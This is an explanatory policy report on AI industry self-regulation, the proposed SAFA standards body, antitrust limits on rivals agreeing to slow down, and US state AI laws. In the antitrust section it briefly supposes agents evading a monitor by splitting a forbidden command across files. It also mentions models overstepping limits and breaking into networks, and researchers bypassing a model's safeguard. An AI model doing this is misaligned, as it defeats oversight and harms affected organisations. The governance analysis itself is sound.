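Hassabis's main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government regulator. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it.

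FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers and keep records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of these rules, usually after inviting public comment. FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It can demand documents and testimony from its members, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA.

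FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began in 1939 with voluntary membership for brokers. But the law let its members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so firms that stayed out had trouble competing. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983. A voluntary body can therefore last for decades if staying out is expensive. AI companies could try something similar, for example by charging non-members more for cloud computing, but without similar legal permission they would risk an antitrust case.

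### How far the comparison holds

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition for the US market | Not settled |
| Government role | The SEC approves most rules and inspects FINRA | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None |
| Examination | FINRA can demand records and testimony | The body tests models that developers submit | Undecided whether the body would run tests |
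| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Board | More public than industry members | Mostly independent, according to Hassabis | Not settled |

A voluntary AI body's main weakness would be that it couldn't compel developers to comply. A broker that fails an examination can't resign from FINRA and keep trading with the public, but a developer that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary body and release the model anyway. The developer would suffer some embarrassment, but in the earlier worked example, even a high chance of detection achieved little when the penalty was small.

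FINRA also has so many members that it can offend one without risking much of its budget. If three developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, any of them could threaten to withdraw a third of its budget. A legally required levy would weaken that threat, but an independent board would not, because the board would still need money to run the tests.

FINRA's work is also easier, because it mostly checks whether firms have followed known rules, while an AI body would have to discover what a new model can do, which its developer may not know. Even so, examiners from FINRA and the SEC visited Bernard Madoff's firm over the years without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. FINRA said it had no authority over the advisory business where Madoff ran the scheme. A body that tested only models about to be released could similarly miss a dangerous model that a developer kept for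 its own use.

The NASD's record shows why a self-regulator needs a supervisor. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on its Nasdaq market rarely quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. Two years later the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police its own members, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. Outsiders could detect the problem because the prices were public, and the SEC had the power to make the NASD fix it. The AI companies' September plan has no equivalent of the SEC. Google's June version has a supervising agency, but auditors would submit their final reports confidentially, so outside researchers would have little to study.

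A private body may also need government supervision before it can use strong penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could shut a developer out of the market would probably face the same objection.

### How the government dropped out

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, other developers and European officials before he published his proposal, and he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), however, contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's call for a federal agency that could block models from its first day and with Altman's call for an American-led international forum. Altman's forum would certify companies and countries, and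 would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. According to 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Zuckerberg wrote the accord, which may help explain why it contains no common standard, though the regular meetings it promises could still lead to one.

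OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two. Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight.

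The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch, a list of members or any finished standards.

SAFA's four main jobs would be to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out what the companies' existing promises require in practice, and certify auditors. The last two would be especially useful because the safety frameworks are vague and the accord settles little about auditors.

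The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. Without its own tests, SAFA would depend on CAISI or on evaluators that the developers hire, but running them would mean evaluating the products of the companies that funded it.

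ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders. Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI, and Prabhakar directed science policy under Biden. Krishnan had earlier ruled out "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He might find it easier than most to keep SAFA on good terms with the White House, but he would be a surprising choice if the founders wanted it to become a strict regulator.

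The possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Her knowledge of how developers' safety claims go wrong would help SAFA. But if SAFA also certified evaluators, she would be advising the organisation that decided whether to certify METR.

SAFA would have competition. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which plans to write specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether AI systems meet international standards. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits its signatories to common technical standards and some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. If these efforts produce different standards, a developer could choose the easiest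 to meet and advertise its compliance.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to an industry safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) announced that they were founding it with Microsoft to advance safety research, develop tests and benchmarks, and collect best practices in a public library. Other frontier developers can join, though xAI was still not a member in July 2026. The Forum helps its members learn from one another, but it does not license models or punish companies that ignore its advice. Google suggests that the regulator it proposes could turn some of the Forum's guidelines into rules.

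The Forum has also helped its members defend a shared commercial interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies used the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that were improving their own models with results extracted from the companies' models. Each company gains from this exchange without having to slow down. A standards body would have to tell a member that its model had failed, possibly just before an expensive launch. The Forum's success at sharing information is little evidence that its members would accept that.

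李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum doubted SAFA would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another institution. SAFA's planned work on incident reports and auditors goes beyond the Forum's, but the doubt will remain reasonable until SAFA can penalise a founder.

### Reasons to join or stay out

Hassabis expects prestige to attract developers, because being tested would show that a company had reached the frontier. But under his written proposal, a company would earn the title of "Frontier Lab" by building a model that met the benchmarks. It could then decline the voluntary safety review and still have the title. The body could address this by giving a separate mark to models that passed the review.

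Customers might value such a mark. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* cites a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. The British Standards Institution, which publicised the figure, sells such assessments. Business leaders also may not pay for what they say they would trust. Still, a certificate would help a bank that must justify its choice of supplier, particularly if its insurer asks for one.

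The fear of sudden government action is probably a stronger motive. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, after Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It then spent about two and a half weeks negotiating to restore them, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to avoid a similar shutdown.

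Developers would care a great deal about the length of the review. A developer that joined and delayed every release by 30 days to prevent a shutdown of two and a half weeks would lose more time than it saved, even if the shutdown were otherwise certain. This comparison makes joining look worse than it is, because a developer could submit a nearly finished model while it prepared the launch, and losing a product that customers already depend on does more damage than releasing it late.

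TechCentral points out that a standards body would not take away the government's export-control powers. Officials might leave a model alone if it had passed a test from a body under federal oversight, or they might at least find a ban harder to justify. A pass from SAFA would influence them less, since no agency would have helped set the test. The companies therefore lost part of their reason for joining when the government dropped out.

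Staying out also has advantages. A developer would keep its unreleased models secret, avoid the cost of the tests and launch whenever it liked. It would not risk a failing grade that a court or a journalist might later see. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta also rejects review before release on strategic grounds, arguing that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. That would let officials see a model earlier than Hassabis's plan would, although Meta's statement does not mention outside audits.

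A developer might also decide that it benefits most by staying out while others join. If SAFA makes the public trust AI more, Meta can gain some of that trust without submitting a model for testing. If a non-member causes an accident, the members may lose customers too. The developers that members most want tested, including Chinese ones, are therefore likely to be the least willing to join voluntarily.

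### Whether incumbents would write the rules for themselves

Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with all three founders, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, his dispute is about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. Cohere has since signed the Paris call, which is consistent with his claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules.

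Economists call one version of this worry raising rivals' costs. Suppose complying with a standard costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. That would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million, so the larger developer might welcome the rule even though it also has to pay. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes this argument against Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who thought drinking wrong, and of bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were closed. The article says Amodei is both the preacher and the bootlegger.

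A company can profit from a good rule, so the argument about motives doesn't settle whether the tests are needed, but it is a reason to check whom the rule covers. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those of startups and universities. In June, Anthropic proposed that federal rules cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For a developer at the $500 million threshold, the $20 million in the example would be 4 percent of revenue.

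The two exemptions would treat a small company with a very capable model differently. Hassabis's rule would require testing the model, because its capabilities make it dangerous. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the company until it grew, because size determines how well it can bear the cost. Hassabis's rule is better suited to preventing a catastrophe, and a public fund could pay for testing at companies that can't afford it.

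Either exemption addresses much of the complaint about cost, but less of the complaint about power. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its founders could lower the threshold to cover a smaller rival that became a threat. Exempt companies could also lose sales if customers came to expect a certificate from everyone. A uniform rule can also be harder on developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that runs its model on its own servers can patch a weakness after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. That may justify strict tests for open-weight models, but the three founders, whose leading models are closed, should not be the only ones to decide how strict those tests are.

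The opponents include large companies as well as small ones. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, which are among the richest companies in the world, helped to stop the version with government oversight. Gomez praised Trump for opposing self-regulation, but the collapse of the public-private plan left the three largest American developers to write the first draft alone, which is closer to what Gomez feared.

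Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more worried that industry rules will serve the whole industry at the public's expense. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he considers how to make developers decide in the public interest. TechCentral reports his warning that a process involving only the companies will solve their own problems and give governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

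Google's June plan partly supports his argument. It would give auditors predefined sets of documents, such as the technical summaries that developers publish with their models, and let companies respond to findings and plan corrections before a report became final. Both provisions have a legitimate purpose, since they protect secrets and give companies time to close security holes. But METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's data on the Hugging Face incident because they could ask for material that OpenAI had not supplied. An auditor with a fixed list of documents might have missed those gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* also objects to the plan's scope. Google would reserve the special regulator for national-security risks and leave most other harms to existing law, which helps Google define what counts as an AI problem.

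Wheeler also thinks voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He points out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries or banks that ignored them faced real penalties. The example also supports SAFA's defenders, because the Basel committee has no legal authority of its own. National regulators give its standards force by writing them into their rules. SAFA could begin the same way, by writing standards that governments, insurers or large customers later enforce. Its founders would then need to publish the standards in enough detail for others to use, and accept that outsiders might make them stricter.

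## Agreements between rivals to slow down, and antitrust law

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without needing anyone's permission. If it had agreed with OpenAI and Google that each would delay a model by six weeks, the three companies might have broken the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A violation requires at least two parties, so a company that slows down entirely on its own does not break it. This protection does not cover the joint limits that Amodei asks for in his second step.

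The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can take companies to court over such agreements. So can customers, who collect three times their losses if they win.

### How courts judge an agreement

Courts read the act as banning only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, an agreement is illegal once the plaintiff proves it exists, and the court does not consider the reasons for it. The per se rule covers agreements that almost always hurt customers, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

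The Supreme Court set out the per se rule most famously in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Large oil companies had agreed to buy up surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from depressing prices. The companies said they were ending ruinous competition, but the Court refused to consider whether the resulting prices were reasonable.

The Supreme Court also rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

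In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C. refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might well have given the clients a better defence. The Supreme Court still found the boycott illegal per se, and compared the rule to a speed limit, which a driver breaks even if nobody gets hurt. AI companies that agreed to slow down to prevent a catastrophe would have a better motive than raising fees, but courts have given motives little weight in these cases.

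Courts sometimes set aside the per se rule for unfamiliar arrangements, or for industries that need some cooperation to have a product at all, as Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead's example is college sport, where rival teams have to agree on the rules of the game. A joint slowdown of AI would be unfamiliar, but developers could hardly call it essential to the product, because they already sell frontier models without one.

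### Four agreements, from least to most risky

Suppose that three leading developers are worried about models that can break into computer networks.

The mildest agreement rivals could make is to share safety findings. For example, one company might discover that its agents evade a monitor by splitting a forbidden command across several files, and tell the others how to detect this. A court would apply the rule of reason and very probably approve, because each company remains as free to compete as before. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC took this view of sharing information about cyber threats, as long as companies share technical details and not prices, output or business plans. It also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that genuine safety collaboration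 needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

The main danger is that companies will reveal commercial secrets when they share safety findings. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn how good it is and when it will launch, and then feel less need to hurry. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny over unreleased ones. Asked in April about the developers' joint work against Chinese copying, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said his team monitors it, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

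The three could also adopt a common test, such as 200 simulated company networks, and publish how many each model breaks into. Each company would still decide what to do about its own score. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to joint standards, because customers gain from being able to compare products. The developers could still lose an antitrust case if they rigged the test. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from liability. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that setting AI safety thresholds offers a similar opportunity. Independent scientists and a right of appeal would be the best protection against a charge of rigging.

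The legal risk rises sharply if the developers promise one another not to release any model that breaks into more than ten of the 200 networks, because each has then agreed with its rivals to keep a product off the market. Their best defence is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a court applies the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that this doctrine protects agreements to prevent catastrophes, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The defence would be strongest if the ban belonged to a real testing programme, used an objective test and ended once a company had fixed its model. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly thinks the developers should have proposed joint safety protocols that would result in slower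 releases, instead of announcing a slowdown.

Whether an agreement to pause is legal could depend on small differences in its design. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if one developer's model fails a test, the others must also stop work on similar models. He thinks a direct contract between the developers could be illegal per se. The scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed separately with the same outside auditor, but one company's failure would still hold back another's products. A promise that covered only a company's own failed models would avoid this problem. A court might well judge such a promise under the rule of reason, though that is uncertain.

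A cap on training compute would be the hardest to defend. The three might agree, for example, not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power for a year. The cap would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, and its whole purpose would be to slow improvement. A court would probably treat it as a plain restriction of output, which is illegal per se. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement in that category. The Justice Department has also challenged an alleged joint slowdown before. In 1969 it accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, but they settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

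Lawrence responds that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. This argument avoids the engineers' mistake of calling competition bad, because it defends the cap as good for output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cap costs customers $10 billion in lost improvements and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by two percentage points. It then saves them $20 billion on average, which is more than it costs. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it saves $5 billion, which is less than it costs. The developers would have to prove which figure was closer, and researchers can't yet measure the risk that finely. Under the per se rule, the developers could not present the calculation at all.

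### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint treats the essay as an offer and the rivals' public replies as acceptance, and that it contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

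In their complaint, the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's written statement that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They cite Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that publicly asks whether a plan is legal will create evidence that can be used against it.

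The plaintiffs do not dispute that AI may be dangerous. They argue that rivals may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court told the engineers something similar. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction against joint limits on speed, computing power or release dates, but accept that each company may slow down independently. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

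The claim that there was an agreement looks weak. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to offer facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. Musk and Altman both welcomed the essay, but neither committed his company to a particular pace.

Even a weak case takes time and money to defend, and the damages can be large. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 10 percent less to them for a year. They lose $240 million, which the law triples to $720 million, and a court can make any one defendant pay all of it. A general counsel may therefore advise against a plan that would probably survive in court.

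### What the research act protects

Congress has reduced this risk for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and renamed in 1993, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of the venture, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages, so the award in the example would fall from $720 million to $240 million. Partners who win in court can sometimes recover their legal fees.

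The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably protect a contract between developers to share safety findings or build a common test. It is less helpful for informal cooperation, because the guarantee applies to making or performing a contract.

The act would not protect the release ban or the compute cap. It excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products, and most limits on the research they do outside the venture. It also excludes dividing up markets and exchanging information about prices or costs that the venture doesn't need.

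Since 2004 the act has also protected organisations that write voluntary standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, might qualify if it gave outsiders a real role. But this protection doesn't extend to the companies that participate in the organisation, so a court could still hold the three founders liable for what they agreed at SAFA's meetings.

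### Proposals to make cooperation safer

| Proposal | Who would grant it | What it could cover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | Shared findings and common tests, perhaps release bans | Private plaintiffs can sue anyway, and a later administration can withdraw it |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | One plan that the companies describe in detail | The department may refuse to say what it would do |
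| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | Whatever the text names, including a cap | A broad one could shelter an ordinary cartel |
| Government mediation | The president or an agency | Only what an existing statute allows | Companies may mistake encouragement for immunity |

Guidance would be the quickest to issue, but there is less of it now. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how competitors can collaborate legally. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the department's antitrust division, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate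 use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as an explanation of how prosecutors will judge companies' own compliance.

Reviving the old guidelines unchanged would not help with a slowdown. Under them, a research collaboration was presumed lawful if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. An agreement to slow the frontier works only if nearly every frontier developer joins, and then fewer than three comparable efforts may remain outside it. The old safety zone would therefore have protected smaller agreements, which are less able to slow AI development.

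A business review letter suits a specific plan, such as a release ban. The companies describe what they intend to do, and the department says it does not presently intend to sue, says it will sue, or declines to say. If it declines, the companies have disclosed a risky plan to the prosecutor without learning whether it would sue. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention. Woodward offered the developers a meeting and said on 17 September that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

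Congress could go further, because a statute can bind private plaintiffs. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. It would protect companies that share safety findings, but a promise to withhold a model may not count as either information or assistance. Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow pauses as well, if they respond to a specific danger and the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

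Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulation together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also mostly opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, which would limit what guidance could allow.

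Amodei would prefer the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An agency can promise not to sue, but it can't stop customers or states from suing. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that federal officials had known about their buying programme, and the Court answered that even tacit approval gave them no immunity. The same reasoning would apply to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the White House told to agree on safety standards among themselves.

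Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives the president a formal way to protect such talks. He can approve voluntary agreements between companies if the agreements serve national defence, and participants then have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the president would have to decide that slowing AI serves national defence, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

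### European competition law

American permission would not protect the developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it makes an exception for some that improve products or promote technical progress. To qualify, an agreement must give customers a fair share of the benefit, include only indispensable restrictions, and leave enough competition in place. Developers could at least argue that a release ban meets these conditions. They would have more trouble showing that a general compute cap was indispensable.

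In the closest European case, German carmakers that had worked together on cleaning diesel exhaust agreed not to clean it better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed not to exceed the requirements of a common safety test. Roger Alford, a former official in the American antitrust division, warns in Clubic's article that a joint decision to hold back safety measures could bring charges in the United States as well. A shared minimum that any company may exceed avoids this problem.

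### Whether the leaders need permission

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have invented an obstacle to slowing down. In a post of 13 September, quoted at length in Townhall (2026), he responded to their calls for pacing with "go ahead". He argues that the two companies are the frontier, and that by their own account their lead is growing, so they can slow the frontier by slowing themselves. He also sees commercial reasons for them to do so, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack would expose the developer to huge liability claims. He thinks insisting on new regulation first would look like blackmail.

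Sacks is right that neither company needs a waiver to slow down on its own, and OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that short slowdowns are possible. But he suggests that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, and section 1 may forbid the two companies from making that agreement with each other. His claim that they have a duopoly is also doubtful, given the strength of Google's Gemini models.

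A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic says that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do next. In July, the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware. A company that was three months ahead and dropped to half speed would lose its lead in six months if its rivals kept their pace. Slowing down alone can therefore give a company time to repair a safeguard, but probably not the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

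Altman's position is narrower than Sacks's. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin providing confidence that frontier AI is safe. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Both statements fit the law as long as the companies limit their cooperation to hiring evaluators, sharing findings and developing tests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over waivers suggests. Amodei's request for a waiver makes more sense for agreements to limit the pace of development, which Altman's statement does not mention.

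The law also allows a company to watch its rivals and independently decide to match them. If evaluators published evidence that one developer had slowed down, another could follow without communicating with it. In the earlier worked example, this would make racing easier to detect but would not add a penalty for it. Felstead observes that the features that keep a pause in place, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

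Antitrust law does little to stop rival developers from sharing safety findings or adopting fair common tests. It is unclear whether they may agree not to release models that fail such a test. The law probably prohibits a private agreement to cap training compute, even one made for good reasons. Developers that want a binding cap need Congress either to permit their agreement or to impose the cap itself, since a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with its rivals.

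## Legislation pursued alongside voluntary standards

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei published his three steps, OpenAI announced that it would pursue legislation and industry standards at the same time. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its policy chief, Lehane (2026), promised that the company would press Congress for mandatory safety rules, support state laws until Congress acts, write industry standards "with or without government support", and argue for compatible standards abroad.

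Working in parallel means that a delay on one level need not hold up the others. OpenAI wants to begin by requiring developers to monitor for models that overstep their limits and to promptly tell any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development. OpenAI can adopt that practice immediately, the planned standards body could write it down for other developers, and a state could make it compulsory, all before Congress votes. Lehane says industry standards should complement binding law, not replace it. But a company with several sets of requirements to choose from may measure itself against the easiest, as OpenAI did in November when it compared its evaluator agreements with the White House accord.

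### How state laws could become a federal one

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for its route to a federal law, in which several states pass similar laws, developers adjust to them, and Congress then adopts the shared provisions nationally. A developer that sells in every state has to meet the strictest large state's rules anyway, so a federal version costs it little more and may spare it from dealing with several regulators. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation.

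California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

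New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

These laws make a company's promises harder to break, but they don't require a particular level of safety. A California developer with a weak framework complies by following it, and can weaken it further by publishing the change and the reasons for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately.

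OpenAI somewhat overstates how much the states agree. Its list of minimum federal requirements includes annual audits, which only Illinois had made compulsory, although Massachusetts was considering them. A federal law based strictly on what the three states share would leave out the requirement most relevant to checking developers. Much will also depend on enforcement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

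OpenAI also endorsed four more California bills in September. All four had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Make AI auditors register and meet rules on independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use |
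| AB 1864 | Make companies that synthesise genes, or build machines that do, follow federal screening standards |

The first two would help settle who may audit a developer, which the White House accord leaves open. AB 1864 instead guards against a failure of the developers' own safeguards. Someone who got a virus design from a model would still need to order the genetic material, and the supplier could refuse.

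### OpenAI's federal blueprint

The company's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Separately, CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine internal use, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei's November principles would go further by letting a regulator block a model.

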